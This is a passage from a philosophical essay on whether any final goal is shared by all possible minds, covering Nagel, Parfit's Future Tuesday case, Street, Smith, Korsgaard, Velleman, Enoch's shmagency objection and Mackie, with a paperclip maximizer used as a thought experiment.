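The claim that every mind has reason to prevent anyone's pain is a much larger step. Nagel explains this step with two of Parfit's terms. A reason is *agent-relative* if its general form refers essentially to the person who has it, as in "This would be in his own interest." It is *agent-neutral* if it does not, as in "This would reduce the amount of misery in the world." If something is good for Jones and bad for Smith, Jones may have an agent-relative reason to want it, and Smith may have one to want to prevent it. Agent-neutral reasons apply to both of them.

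Nagel imagines a man in hospital with severe burns. The man understands why his own pain gives him a reason to want a painkiller, and why his groaning neighbor's pain gives the neighbor a reason to want one. But he asks how the neighbor's pain could give *him* a reason to want the neighbor to have a painkiller. Nagel calls the question crazy because the neighbor's pain is just as awful as the man's own, which gives the man a reason to want it relieved.

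Nagel also argues that the view that pain is bad only for the person who has it has a peculiar result. Someone with a headache would have a reason to take aspirin, but there would be no impersonal reason for him to have it, meaning a reason that doesn't depend on anyone's particular point of view. An egoist may not find this peculiar, since two chess players can each have a reason to try to win without there being an impersonal reason for White to win. Nagel would answer that avoiding pain is not a personal project like winning at chess, because people choose to care about chess, but pain makes them want it to stop before they have chosen anything.

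That difference is real, but a desire can be involuntary and still be concerned only with oneself. Carlson (1990), in *Pain and the quantum leap to agent-neutral value*, objects that even if everyone's pain is equally awful, Nagel has not shown that this awfulness is agent-neutral. Each person's pain might be awful only for that person.

Nagel's best reply appeals to what people notice when they are in pain. In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), he says the thought that the pain is *mine* plays no part in perceiving its badness. The sufferer's attitude is more like "This experience ought not to go on, whoever is having it." Rachels (2002) examined several arguments of this kind and rejected all but one. Among those he rejected was the argument that pain would seem bad even to someone who could not think about its relation to himself. The remaining argument is that people who look inward seem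 to have a reason to end their pain that has nothing to do with its being theirs. Rachels thinks this provides some grounds for rejecting egoism, a much weaker conclusion than Nagel's claim that the answer is obvious.

Korsgaard holds that values are intersubjective and depend on the relations between persons, so she rejects the choice between agent-relative and agent-neutral values. On this view, the man in the next bed could have a claim on his neighbor's help even if his pain is not bad from an impersonal standpoint. It is less clear that he would have a claim on a mind that could not enter into any relation with him.

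If Nagel is right, pain gives a reason to every mind that can have reasons, including one that feels nothing. Such a mind could pursue goals and predict exactly when people will scream, but it would never feel pain itself. If, as Rachels thinks, the evidence that pain is bad comes from feeling it, this mind may not fully understand pain, in which case its indifference does not support premise (1). A better example would be a mind that has felt agony, hates it, and does not care at all when others feel it. Nagel can say that this mind ignores a reason it has, but it still does not share the goal of preventing everyone's pain.

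## Whether some final goals are irrational in themselves

Hume thought reason could fault a goal only if it depended on a false belief or the person chose the wrong means. If he was wrong, reason would rule out some final goals and might even require others, so minds that reason well may have more in common than he allowed. The most famous example of a goal that reason supposedly rules out comes from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984).

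### The man who ignores future Tuesdays

Parfit imagines a man who cares a great deal, and equally, about pleasure and pain in every part of his future, except that he never cares about what he will feel on a future Tuesday. He would choose a very painful operation next Tuesday over a much less painful one next Wednesday. When Tuesday comes, he minds the pain as much as anyone would.

The man has no false beliefs that would explain this. He knows the Tuesday operation will hurt more and that he is the one who will feel it. He knows that Tuesday is just a name on a calendar. He doesn't think the extra suffering will toughen him or make up for his sins, either of which might give him a reason to choose it.

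Suppose the Tuesday operation involves 100 units of pain and the Wednesday operation 10. Most people would assign these utilities of −100 and −10 and choose Wednesday. The man who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays assigns them 0 and −10, so he correctly works out that Tuesday is better by his standards. Bad planning therefore doesn't explain his choice either, and he could still be highly intelligent in Bostrom's sense.

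Parfit thinks the man is irrational because the only thing he can say for his choice is that the agony will be on a Tuesday, and that is no reason to prefer it. "Preferring the worse of two pains, for no reason, is irrational," he writes. By "irrational" he means open to rational criticism, which is a matter of degree. He thinks Hume missed this kind of criticism by overlooking people's reasons for wanting things, which are usually features of what they want. For example, someone's reason for reading a book is that it is witty, not that he wants to read it. Parfit says it is irrational to want something that is in no way worth wanting, and more irrational to want something worth avoiding.

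This rules out fewer goals than one might expect. Parfit doesn't think it irrational to love cold showers or to hate the sound of squeaking chalk. He also defends wanting there to be parsley on the moon, a whim that Nagel invented. His clearest examples of irrationality are attitudes that draw an arbitrary line. One man cares half as much about any pain more than a year away, so he would rather have three weeks of pain in 13 months than two weeks of it in 11 months. Another gives generously to disaster victims within a mile of his home but won't help those a quarter of a mile further out.

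Nobody is quite like these men, but many people put off an ordeal even though they know the delay will make it worse. In Cogito's *An Interview with Derek Parfit* (1995), Parfit compares this common bias toward the near future with indifference to future Tuesdays. He thinks both are arbitrary, though the indifference to Tuesdays is more obviously so.

However, someone who didn't care about any future pain would not be drawing an arbitrary line. Hauke, in *Against Subjectivism*, replies that such a person has only made the mistake worse, since a consistent person can be "more consistently irrational". This is a natural reply for a realist, but it now criticizes the person for ignoring pain that deserves concern, rather than for treating similar pains differently. Consistency alone cannot establish that pain deserves concern.

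### The agony argument

Parfit defends this stronger charge in *On What Matters* (2011). His target is subjectivism about reasons, the view that what people have reason to do depends on what they want, or would want if they knew the facts and thought clearly. He argues roughly as follows:

1. Someone could know all the facts, think clearly, and have no present desire that avoiding some future agony would satisfy.
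2. If subjectivism is true, this person has no reason now to avoid the agony.
3. But everyone has a reason to avoid future agony.
4. So subjectivism is false.

Shemmer (2020) gives a more ordinary example in *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring*. A young mountaineer jumps from rock to rock at the edge of a cliff without a rope. If he falls, he may be in pain for the rest of his life and curse his younger self, but at the moment he doesn't care about that at all. Shemmer asks whether he has a reason to use a rope.

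Some subjectivists, including Sharon Street, reject premise (3). They say that future agony gives people no reason to act now unless they already care about it. David Sobel, another subjectivist, accepts (3) and rejects (2). He proposes that if people will later have a reason to get something, they have a reason now to help bring it about. Agony is by definition a state that people want to end while they are in it. The mountaineer will therefore have a reason to end his agony when it comes, and by Sobel's principle he already has a reason to use a rope. The man who ignores future Tuesdays likewise has a reason to choose Wednesday.

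Shemmer objects that Sobel assumes what he needs to prove, namely that a person's future concerns should count now. The principle also has strange results. Someone who expects to lose all his intellectual interests and care only about money would have to start helping his future self get rich. Sobel argues that the present and future selves are the same person, so the reasons belong to that person throughout. Shemmer answers that his birthday ten years from now is also his, but this doesn't mean he should celebrate it today.

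Shemmer himself thinks people are sometimes justified in having stable policies about their future, partly because they often misjudge what they really care about now. On this view, future agony would give a present reason to some people but not to others. The view fits subjectivism better than Sobel's principle does, but it still conflicts with premise (3).

Premise (3) is hard to deny, and Parfit has a good case for treating it as more certain than any theory of reasons. But nearly everyone cares about future agony, so a subjectivist can say that people find (3) obvious because they cannot easily set this concern aside. And even if (3) is true, it concerns only each mind's *own* agony, so it does not give different minds a shared goal.

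### Filling in the Tuesday case

Street's reply to Parfit is *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009). She argues that the man seems plainly irrational only because Parfit describes him so briefly, and she considers two ways of filling in the details.

On the first reading, the man's preferences change at midnight, as in Parfit's description. On Monday he ensures that the agony will happen on Tuesday, perhaps by hiding the painkillers, and on Tuesday he searches desperately for them. His behavior may then seem wrong because one self is making another suffer against its will, rather than because one person has an irrational preference.

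On the second, his preferences stay the same all week, so he is indifferent to Tuesday's pain even on Tuesday. Street calls this character Indy. Perhaps because of a bizarre evolutionary history, he regularly becomes detached from pain for a period that happens to fall on Tuesdays. He still feels the pain, but like a monk who walks calmly over hot coals, he doesn't suffer from it in the ordinary way. Indy is very strange, but having his operation on a Tuesday no longer seems irrational.

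Chappell (2009), in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference*, argues that this second version raises a different question. If Indy were locked in a dungeon without a calendar, he could tell it was Tuesday because he had stopped minding pain. His pain on Tuesdays is therefore different from his pain on other days, and he may just prefer to have operations when they will cause him less suffering, as most people would.

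Chappell proposes a third version, in which the man, Indy, has the same psychology every day and his preferences are about Tuesdays as such. To test for this, we could offer him a choice between two sessions in a machine that produces experiences. The first would give him intense suffering on Tuesday while making him believe it was Wednesday, so that he could not detach himself from the pain. The second would give him moderate suffering on Wednesday. If he chooses the Wednesday session, he was never indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays, and if he chooses the Tuesday session, he no longer seems reasonable.

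This is a good answer to Street. It removes the detachment that made Indy seem sane without bringing back the conflict between selves. The man in the machine might want the pain to stop, but only because he was wrong about the date. Still, Chappell's conclusion that this man is irrational relies on intuition. Street could agree that no human being would choose as he does and still deny that he is making a mistake. Chappell's version shows that Street cannot explain away every case of this kind, but it doesn't show that her theory of reasons is false.

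### Ideally coherent eccentrics

Street is a constructivist who holds that what is valuable for someone is whatever follows from that person's own evaluative standpoint. Walden quotes her view that the content of people's reasons depends on starting points that could have been different, and that no substantive moral conclusions follow merely from the fact that someone makes judgments about reasons. She therefore accepts that there could be "ideally coherent eccentrics", people who know all the facts, reason perfectly, and have values that fit together, but who value something bizarre or horrible.

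One of her examples comes from John Rawls, who imagined a man who earns his living by solving difficult mathematical problems, but whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass. Rawls thought people who met him would first look for some other explanation, such as a neurosis. But if this really was the man's nature, Rawls accepted that counting grass was good for him.

Another example is Allan Gibbard's "ideally coherent Caligula", named after the Roman emperor, whose only aim is to make other people suffer as much as possible. Street's theory implies that he has reason to torture people, which critics call absurd. Conversely, they object that on her theory, someone would have no reason to save a drowning child if doing so served nothing they valued, even when it required no sacrifice.

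Street thinks we should imagine these characters in detail before deciding that they are mistaken. Cruel people usually also want admiration, safety or company, and their cruelty often keeps them from getting these things. To make Caligula coherent, we have to remove every such desire that conflicts with torturing people, along with any sympathy. The result is more like an alien than an unusually wicked human, and we have much less experience to rely on in judging whether an alien is irrational.

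This reply works better for the grass counter than for Caligula. Indy came to seem sane because the added details meant that he would not suffer much on Tuesday. Adding details about Caligula's mind does not make his victims suffer less. A realist can agree that Caligula is alien and still hold that their agony gives him a reason to stop. But the realist cannot say that Caligula has overlooked their agony, since he knows exactly how much they suffer and tortures them because of it.

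### Whether fully rational agents would converge

Michael Smith defended the Humean theory of motivation, but he argued in *The Moral Problem* (1994) that reason limits what people can want for its own sake. As Smith (2024) recounts in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, he had claimed that something is desirable in itself only if everyone whose desires were immune to reasoned criticism would want it. By "everyone" he meant every possible being. If only actual people counted and they all happened to want only pleasure, their agreement would be an accident, and something else would be good in a world whose inhabitants wanted something else.

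This is close to the universality requirement, but it applies only to minds that are fully rational. If there is no goal on which they would all converge, then by Smith's definition nothing is desirable in itself. He therefore needed some feature of rationality that would make them converge. Several of the standards he discusses apply without any assumptions about what is good:

- *Knowledge of means.* This would not give a paperclip maximizer a new final goal.
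- *Coherence and unity.* These standards count against people whose desires conflict, but the grass counter's desires do not.
- *Generality.* This may count against the man who ignores future Tuesdays, because his concern singles out one day of the week. But Caligula's desire that everyone else should suffer is perfectly general.
- *Imagination.* Bernard Williams suggested that people are open to criticism if they lack a desire that they would have if they vividly imagined its object. But Caligula might vividly imagine his victims' pain and want more of it.

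Smith agrees that such standards do not guarantee convergence. In *The Moral Problem* he relied instead on moral argument. He thought that when coherent people change their minds about what is desirable, their desires change to match. He expected that as religion lost influence and people became better at critical thinking, their arguments would improve and their views would converge.

An argument's conclusions are only as credible as its premises. Smith illustrates this with two excellent philosophers called Shinger and Shcanlon. Shinger is a utilitarian, who thinks we should do whatever brings about the most well-being. Shcanlon is a contractualist, who thinks we should follow principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Each considers the other's premises carefully and finds satisfying grounds for rejecting them. Smith had defined what is desirable as what ideal reasoners would converge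 on, so it would be circular to define the ideal reasoner as the one whose premises lead to the truth about what is desirable. He had tried to exclude people guilty of group-think or intellectual arrogance, but he now admits that he could not explain what these were without assuming which views were right.

He concludes that this part of the book failed. He now thinks that people's non-moral goals may differ without anyone being at fault, though he still argues, from the nature of agency, that all ideal agents would share certain desires. Anyone who claims that rational minds would agree faces his earlier difficulty. Unless "rational" already includes caring about the right things, there is little reason to expect Caligula to agree with his victims. If it does, we must know what is worth caring about before we can tell which minds are rational.

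### Reasons that nobody can define

Parfit avoids Smith's circle because he does not think agreement makes anything good. In his later work he treats the idea of a reason as basic. Nobody can helpfully explain it in other words, so people have to learn it from examples, such as the thought that we always have a reason to want to avoid agony. These reasons are "irreducible", meaning they are not just facts about what people want or would want after reflection.

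One challenge to this view is that its examples do not explain enough. If we knew nothing about what irreducible reasons favor, we could not rule out that everyone has one to hum on Thursdays, and it would be unclear why anyone should care. Avoiding agony is a much more appealing example, but almost everyone already wants to avoid agony, so the example does not show what an irreducible reason adds to what people already want. It also does not show how to settle disagreements, such as those about abortion. Someone who understands the chemical formula for water can use it to classify unfamiliar liquids, but the example of agony provides no comparable test for unfamiliar goals. On this argument, realists need to defend a theory of what is worth wanting rather than rely on obvious examples.

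Stephen Darwall made a related complaint, that such reasons made people's desire to act on them unintelligible. Parfit replied that Darwall would not think so if he had Parfit's concept of a reason. This reply is unlikely to persuade people who doubt that there is such a concept.

The Tuesday example is a better response. It uses a judgment that almost everyone accepts to criticize the bias toward the near future, which almost everyone has. So obvious cases can sometimes help with disputed ones. But this works because the date of a pain makes no difference to how bad it is. We can't use the same method to decide whether counting grass is worth doing, since the grass counter may treat every blade alike.

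### Irrational goals and repugnant ones

Parfit does not think the worst goals are always the most irrational. He calls having no concern for other people deplorable, but says it may not be irrational. He does call a man irrational for helping only people within a mile of him, although this man does far more good than someone who helps nobody. The man who ignores future Tuesdays mainly harms himself, and few people would find him repugnant. Caligula's goal is repugnant whether or not it is irrational.

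In later work, Parfit (2001) also distinguishes what people have reason to do from what it is rational for them to do. Someone who wrongly believes that his hotel is on fire may be rational to jump into a canal, although he has no reason to. Caligula has no such false belief. If his victims' agony gives him a reason to stop, he knows every fact that provides this reason and still ignores it, so Parfit could call him irrational. If it gives him no reason, he is making no mistake, but other people can still hate what he does and have good reason to stop him.

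Whether a goal is irrational or merely repugnant affects which minds count as exceptions to a shared goal. If Caligula's goal is irrational, he is not a counterexample to the claim that all minds that reason well want to prevent suffering. If it is merely repugnant, he reasons as well as anyone but doesn't want to prevent suffering, so the claim is false.

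## Whether being an agent commits one to a goal

Caligula knows the facts, reasons well and wants only to make people suffer. He is still an agent, since he chooses what to do and then does it. Some philosophers think that being an agent is enough to commit him to something that counts against his cruelty. Their view, constitutivism, is that some aim or norm binds every agent because having it is part of being an agent.

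The rules of chess bind everyone who plays, because someone who moves the pieces without regard for the rules isn't playing chess. But nobody has to play. Ferrero (2009), in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*, explains that constitutivists therefore need to claim both that norms of reason and morality follow from the nature of agency and that people can't opt out of agency the way they can opt out of chess.

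Constitutivists differ in how much they claim. David Velleman thinks every agent actually has a certain aim. Korsgaard thinks every agent accepts something that commits it to valuing agency, whether or not it notices. Smith thinks only that every *ideal* agent would have certain desires. Premise (1), that no final goal is shared by all possible minds, is about what minds actually pursue, so only a claim like Velleman's contradicts it directly.

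### Korsgaard's argument from choice

Korsgaard takes her argument from Kant, who used "humanity" for the capacity to set oneself ends by rational choice. It runs roughly as follows:

1. People who choose an end rationally take it to be good.
2. Most ends are good only on some condition. They would not be good if people had no needs or desires, and even a desire is not enough to make its object good, because the desire itself may be bad.
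3. Rational choice supplies what is missing. So people who pursue such ends treat their own rational choice as the source of the ends' goodness.
4. They must therefore treat themselves, as rational choosers, as unconditionally valuable.
5. Every other rational chooser has the same grounds for this, so each person must value rational agency in everyone.

If this argument works, Caligula must value his victims' capacity to choose, because he relies on his own capacity to choose whenever he treats torturing people as worth doing.

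Steps (2) to (4) form a regress. If an end is good only on a condition, we can ask what makes the condition good, and Korsgaard thinks a complete justification must stop at something good without any condition. But this doesn't show that it must stop at rational choice. She finds a similar argument in Aristotle, who stopped at contemplation, or understanding the world. Contemplation would be worth doing even in a perfect world, whereas much of what people value depends on something being wrong. Doctors do worthwhile work because people fall ill, but if a doctor's life were the only good one, people would have nothing to live for once everyone was healthy.

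Kant replied that contemplation is just something else that humans happen to enjoy, so its value, like the value of food, depends on human nature. A critic can ask why the value of rational choice doesn't depend on human nature too.

Korsgaard answers that people who are deciding what to do cannot set choice aside. In *The Sources of Normativity*, her Tanner Lectures of 1992, she points out that people can step back from a desire and ask whether to act on it, so they need reasons. They find these reasons in their "practical identities", the descriptions under which they value themselves, such as being someone's friend or a psychiatrist. A psychiatrist could give up her profession, and with it her reason to keep patients' secrets. But if she had no practical identity at all, she would have no reason to do one thing rather than another. Korsgaard argues that once the psychiatrist realizes this,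 she has to agree that it matters what human beings do, because "you must endorse your own humanity if you are to act at all."

Critics most often reject the step from conferring value to having it, and the step from one's own agency to everyone's.

### Whether the source of value must be valuable

Step (4) assumes that whatever makes other things good must itself be good. Langton sees no more reason to expect this than to expect people who paint things blue to be blue. She notes that war can produce good poets and chicken manure can produce good roses, but admits that these examples may be too quick. Allen Wood, another interpreter of Kant, defends the step by comparing choice with authority. He argues that if we treat someone's recommendations as authoritative, we must already respect that person. Langton doubts that Korsgaard can use this defense, since Wood is a realist about value and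 Korsgaard is not.

In *Valuing Our Humanity* (2021), Korsgaard says she no longer needs the general claim about sources of value. She argues instead from what it means to value a person. People show that they value a friend by treating the friend's interests as important. Someone who treats his own interests as important just because they are his likewise shows that he values himself.

This is a better argument, since admiring roses doesn't show respect for manure. But it applies only to people who think their ends matter because they care about them. An astronomer may study the stars because she thinks knowledge is good whether or not anyone wants it, a view Moore might have shared. She doesn't think she has the power to make her end good, so in her case the argument already fails at step (3). Langton lists this possibility among the gaps in the argument.

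Korsgaard's reply also shows at most that agents *treat* themselves as valuable, which Langton notes they might do without being valuable. Korsgaard rejects this distinction because she thinks all value, including that of people, comes from valuing. Langton objects that this is a bleak conclusion for Maria von Herbert, the reader of Kant who no longer valued anything, including herself. If people have value only because they value themselves, then Maria had none and was right to think she did not matter. Langton thinks Maria was valuable even when she did not value herself.

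Korsgaard could answer that Maria may still have thought her own suffering worth ending, since she asked Kant for something to relieve her emptiness. Step (5), if sound, also requires other people to value Maria whatever she thinks of herself. Neither answer gives Maria the kind of value Langton has in mind, which does not depend on anyone's valuing. But to show that agents share an end, Korsgaard needs only to show that every agent must value agency.

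### From one's own agency to everyone's

Step (5) is harder to defend. Korsgaard concedes that consistency does not establish it. If my humanity gives me reasons, consistency requires me to accept that your humanity gives *you* reasons. But we might each act on our own reasons and be at odds forever. She adds that even if consistency did require me to respect you, I would owe this to myself and not to you.

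She therefore argues that reasons are public, and draws on Ludwig Wittgenstein's argument that nobody could have a language that was impossible in principle to share. If I alone could tell what a word meant, I could never misuse it, because whatever seemed right to me would be right. Korsgaard thinks the same is true of reasons. She also points out that other people are hard to ignore. If someone says "Picture a yellow spot" in a language you know, you will probably picture one. If someone calls your name, you can walk on, but you will feel that you are ignoring them.

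Suppose you are tormenting a stranger, who asks you to imagine being treated the same way. You see that you would resent it and would think your tormentor had an obligation to stop. According to Korsgaard, you have then acknowledged your own obligation to stop, since you are both just people.

This argument is weak because someone can understand a reason without sharing it. An officer who intercepts an enemy's orders can understand them without having any reason to obey them. Caligula understands his victims when they beg him to stop, and takes their begging as a sign that he is succeeding. Korsgaard is right that reasons cannot be private in the sense that nobody else could understand them. But an egoist needs only the weaker claim that one person's reasons need not move another.

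In her 2021 paper, Korsgaard compares humanity to citizenship. Someone may be able to value his own intelligence without caring about anyone else's. But a person who claims the right to vote because he is a citizen cannot deny that right to other citizens. Korsgaard thinks people who treat their ends as good claim a similar standing, which they must also grant to others.

This would support a good deal of morality, since people would have to help others pursue their ends and avoid force and deception. Korsgaard compares force to taking away someone's vote, and deception to tampering with the ballot. But a vote is a say in decisions that bind everyone, and an egoist may claim less than that, such as the authority a householder has over his own kitchen. He grants his neighbors the same authority over theirs, but this does not commit him to helping them pursue their ends.

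### Velleman's aim of making sense of oneself

Velleman begins with the claim that people aim to understand their own behavior in everything they do intentionally. In *Practical Reflection* (1989), he describes someone walking up Fifth Avenue who suddenly cannot remember why, and who stops until he knows what he is doing. Velleman takes this to show that agents have such an aim. On his view, they usually achieve it by doing what would make sense to them, given what they know about themselves, and reasons for an action are considerations that would help it make sense.

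If this is right, all agents share an aim. But it may not be much like an ordinary final goal, because few people would list it among the things they care about. Ferrero notes that in Velleman's earlier work the aim operates below the level of the person, so people may have it without knowing it.

Velleman's theory also provides little basis for morality. If Caligula knows that he is cruel, torturing people makes sense to him. The theory does give people some incentive to behave in ways that others can understand, because a life is easier to make sense of when it fits with the lives around it, and this may favor cooperation. But Caligula could get the same benefit by surrounding himself with people who share his tastes.

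It is also unclear whether every agent must aim to understand itself. A paperclip maximizer would need to predict its own behavior to plan, but it would want to understand itself only as a means to making paperclips. Velleman needs agents to want self-understanding for its own sake, and its usefulness to them does not show that they do.

### Smith's ideal agents

Smith's earlier argument that all fully rational people would want the same things depended on moral reasoning, but he makes no moral assumptions in his newer one. He borrows the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson's idea that some kinds of thing come with a standard for judging their members. A parasite lives off a host, so a good parasite does this well. An agent uses its beliefs to satisfy its desires, so a good agent is good at learning about the world and getting what it wants. An *ideal* agent would do what it has most reason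 to do in any circumstances, not just lucky ones.

Suppose that an ideal agent's desires only had to be coherent and suitably general, as a Humean might say. Two things could still go wrong. Its desires might change over time, so that it now ruins the plans it will have later. Other agents might also get in its way. Smith thinks that ideal agents would be much more secure if they all had two strong desires:

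- that everyone, including their own future selves, should have the capacities to gain knowledge and satisfy their desires;
- that they themselves should not interfere with anyone's use of those capacities, unless that use would interfere with someone else.

He concludes that every agent capable of having reasons has a reason to help others and a reason not to interfere with them, whatever else it wants. Beyond this, people may live as they like. The man who enjoys only counting blades of grass could go on counting, as long as he helped others where he should and did not interfere with them.

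This is more morality than Velleman's aim provides, but Smith admits that it is vague. The argument does not settle how much help is enough, or what to do when helping one person means interfering with another. He thinks that further philosophical argument could make these reasons more precise, but that people would still have to settle some details by agreeing on social rules.

A more basic problem is that agents can make themselves secure without caring about anyone else. They might become powerful enough to overcome all opposition. Smith replies that such an agent would fail in similar situations where it was weaker. But an agent who relies on the good will of others will fail if that good will disappears. Smith hopes that the others' self-control would then restrain them, and he counts living among other ideal agents as part of being ideal. Power might still be the safer choice for an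 agent living among people who aren't ideal.

It is also unclear why an agent should want to be a good example of its kind. A tapeworm that barely feeds is a bad parasite, but that gives no one a reason to help it feed. Smith can answer that agents are different because they are judged by how well they do what they have reason to do. But Caligula could accept this standard and still deny that he has any reason to help anyone.

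### The shmagency objection

Even if every agent must have a certain aim, a being might not care whether it counts as an agent. Enoch (2006), in *Agency, shmagency*, calls such a being a "shmagent", which is very much like an agent but lacks whatever aim the constitutivist says all agents have. Korsgaard, for example, holds that agents constitute themselves by acting. Enoch imagines the shmagent replying, "Perhaps I can't act without aiming at self-constitution, but why should I act?"

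We could say the same about chess. If a man is happy to play a slightly different game, it is no use telling him that his last move was illegal. He would need a reason to play chess, and the rules of chess do not provide one. Enoch concludes that people likewise need a reason to be agents before the aim of agency can bind them, and that the nature of agency cannot supply this reason. Finding a wider activity that includes both agency and shmagency would not help because, as Ferrero points out, Enoch could then imagine a being indifferent to that activity.

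Ferrero's own reply is that agency, unlike chess, is inescapable. People can stop playing chess and consider whether it is worth playing. But they exercise agency when they consider whether something is worth doing, and also in whatever they do instead of playing. A shmagent that asks for a reason to be an agent is therefore already an agent. People can leave agency for a while, for instance by deliberately falling asleep, but they act as agents in deciding to do so and in carrying out the decision.

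Enoch answers that being unable to leave an activity does not give anyone a reason to pursue its aim. A man who could never stop playing chess might still wonder why he should try to win. In *Shmagency Revisited* (2010), Enoch compares this to skepticism about reason. If a skeptic argues against trusting reason, we can object that she is relying on reason herself. This may embarrass her, but it doesn't show that reason is trustworthy, and those of us who trust it still have to answer her argument. Similarly, agents still face the question of why the aim of agency matters, even if no shmagent could coherently ask it.

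Leffler (2019), in *New Shmagency Worries*, agrees that it would be self-defeating for agents to try to become shmagents. But he objects that this reply doesn't cover existing shmagents who consider whether to become agents. Ferrero would say that considering the question makes them agents.

Whether he is right depends on how much "agency" includes. Ferrero uses a minimal definition, on which agents respond to reasons and can ask for them and give them. Anyone who demands a reason is an agent in this sense. But it does not follow that they are trying to make sense of themselves, or that they want everyone to be free from interference. Ferrero argues only that agency is inescapable, and leaves it to others to derive particular norms. The more a constitutivist includes in the definition of agency, the easier it is to imagine someone who asks for reasons but is not an agent.

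Paakkunainen (2018), in *Doing Away with the "Shmagency" Objection to Constitutivism*, argues that constitutivists do not have to show that anyone has a reason to be an agent, because the nature of agency could give agents reasons to act even if they had no reason to be agents. This seems right, since parents can have duties to their children even if they had no good reason to become parents. Silverstein (2015), in *The Shmagency Question*, also thinks that philosophers have overestimated Enoch's objection, because both sides have misunderstood where agency's norm gets its authority. In his view, that authority does not depend on whether agency can justify itself.

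These replies weaken Enoch's objection, but they don't give the aim of agency any more content. Silverstein distinguishes his objection from the complaint that the aim has too little content to answer most practical questions. This second objection is more serious for anyone who hopes to find a substantial goal that all agents share.

### A powerful planner without the aim

A paperclip maximizer could be a real shmagent. It predicts what will happen, makes plans and carries them out, but it may not care about understanding itself or about anyone else's agency. Smith would still count it as an agent, because he counts any being whose behavior we can explain only by its desires and its beliefs about how to satisfy them. That includes great white sharks and perhaps some insects. But the maximizer falls short of the ideal agent. If it can understand that ignoring reasons opens it to criticism,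 it has a reason to help others but ignores that reason. If it can't understand this, then like the shark it has no such reason. Either way, it doesn't share the ideal agent's goals, so premise (1) survives.

Korsgaard would probably say that the maximizer is not an agent in the full sense unless it can step back from its desires and ask whether to act on them. Suppose it asks whether to go on making paperclips and decides that it should. It might still reject step (3) because it thinks that paperclips are good whether or not anyone chooses them. It would want them to exist even if it had never existed. It regards itself only as a means to them, and this is consistent. Korsgaard can reply that it is mistaken about where the value of paperclips comes from. But to show this she needs an argument against realism about value, and the fact that the maximizer makes choices does not provide one.

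If the maximizer cannot reflect, Korsgaard might doubt that it could do science. She argues that alien scientists must have asked themselves what they ought to believe, and so would share our most general concepts of the right and the good, although they might apply them differently. But a machine could correct its predictions when they turned out wrong without ever asking this question, as a spam filter does.

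Constitutivists can fairly say that a machine like this is not an agent, and so not a counterexample to their view, which is only about agents. Ferrero accepts that there can be beings completely indifferent to agency. But the machine would still have a final goal unlike ours, whether or not we call it an agent. If we count it as a mind, it supports premise (1). The argument that nothing is good in itself then also needs premise (2) to apply to the machine. That would mean friendship could be good in itself only if it would attract a machine that cannot ask whether anything is good.

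## Whether what is good in itself must attract every mind

A mind that understands friendship but wants only paperclips is evidence against the goodness of friendship only if anything good in itself would have to attract such a mind. This assumption is premise (2), the universality requirement, of the argument from possible minds. Its best-known support comes from J. L. Mackie's *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977).

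### Mackie's objective good

Mackie thought Plato had given a dramatic picture of what objective values would have to be like. For Plato, people who come to know the Form of the Good, the perfect standard of goodness, learn what to pursue and gain an overriding motive to pursue it. Mackie concluded that any objective good would be sought "by anyone who was acquainted with it", because it would have "to-be-pursuedness" somehow built into it.

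Mackie added that this attraction could not depend on how minds happen to be made. Suppose every mind in the universe loved friendship because each had evolved in groups. Friendship would then be a shared final goal, but not an objective good by Mackie's standard, since the history of these minds would explain its appeal. His standard is therefore stricter than premise (2), which requires universal appeal but no particular explanation for it.

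The lecture notes *Mackie's Argument from Queerness for Nihilism* (2018) set out the standard reading of his argument:

- *Conceptual claim:* If moral values existed, they would have to be objectively prescriptive, with a demand for action built into them.
- *Substantive claim:* Nothing in the world is objectively prescriptive.
- *Conclusion:* Moral values do not exist.

Chemists could argue the same way against phlogiston, the substance that burning things supposedly release. If phlogiston existed, every flammable body would contain it, but no substance is present in all of them.

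Mackie supports the substantive claim by arguing that objectively prescriptive values would be unlike anything else in the universe, and that people would need a special faculty to detect them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mackie's Arguments for the Moral Error Theory* points out that the second objection depends on the first, because only strange properties would require a special faculty. Mackie concludes that people who call cruelty wrong are trying to describe an objective demand that doesn't exist, a view known as error theory.

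None of this mentions possible minds. The argument from possible minds keeps something like Mackie's conceptual claim, but its second step is that some possible mind understands friendship and does not pursue it, rather than that to-be-pursuedness would be strange. This avoids a dispute about how strange a property can be before we should stop believing in it. It also leads to a stronger conclusion. Mackie relies on our experience of the actual world, but if premise (2) is a truth about what goodness is, the mere possibility of an indifferent mind, even one that never exists, would be enough to show that friendship could not be good in itself anywhere.

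In a separate argument, Mackie relied on disagreement among actual people. Cultures disagree about monogamy, for example, and he thought it more likely that their ways of life had shaped their views than that one culture had better access to the moral facts. Critics can reply that cultures share deeper principles. Either way, the argument concerns the best explanation of real disagreements, so imagining aliens who disagree with us does not strengthen it.

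*Mackie Was Not an Error Theorist* disputes the standard reading of Mackie. It argues that he never says moral values must be objective to exist, and that he took them to exist as subjective values, which depend on people's desires and choices. If so, to-be-pursuedness is a condition only on objective goods. Friendship could fail to meet it and still have the kind of final value that Hume found in virtue.

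### Being moved and having a reason

Mackie gave a second illustration, from Samuel Clarke, who thought a situation could have a demand for a certain action built into it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this differs from Plato's picture, because people can ignore a demand, whereas Plato's Good makes them pursue it. Mackie arguably meant something closer to Clarke's picture, since he later wrote that objective prescriptions would give people reasons that do not depend on their desires or purposes.

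The universality requirement is ambiguous in a similar way. It could mean any of these:

- *Every mind is moved.* Any mind that fully understands a good pursues it for its own sake.
- *Every rational mind is moved.* Any mind that fully understands a good, and also reasons well, pursues it for its own sake.
- *Every mind has a reason.* Any mind has a reason to pursue a good, whether or not the good moves it.

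Suppose a paperclip maximizer understands friendship as well as anyone but is indifferent to it. If what is good in itself must move every mind, then friendship is not good in itself. If it need only move rational minds, that conclusion also requires that a mind can be rational and want nothing but paperclips, which Hume and Parfit disagree about. If it need only give every mind a reason, the maximizer's indifference is not enough to show that friendship is not good in itself, because the maximizer might be ignoring a reason it has.

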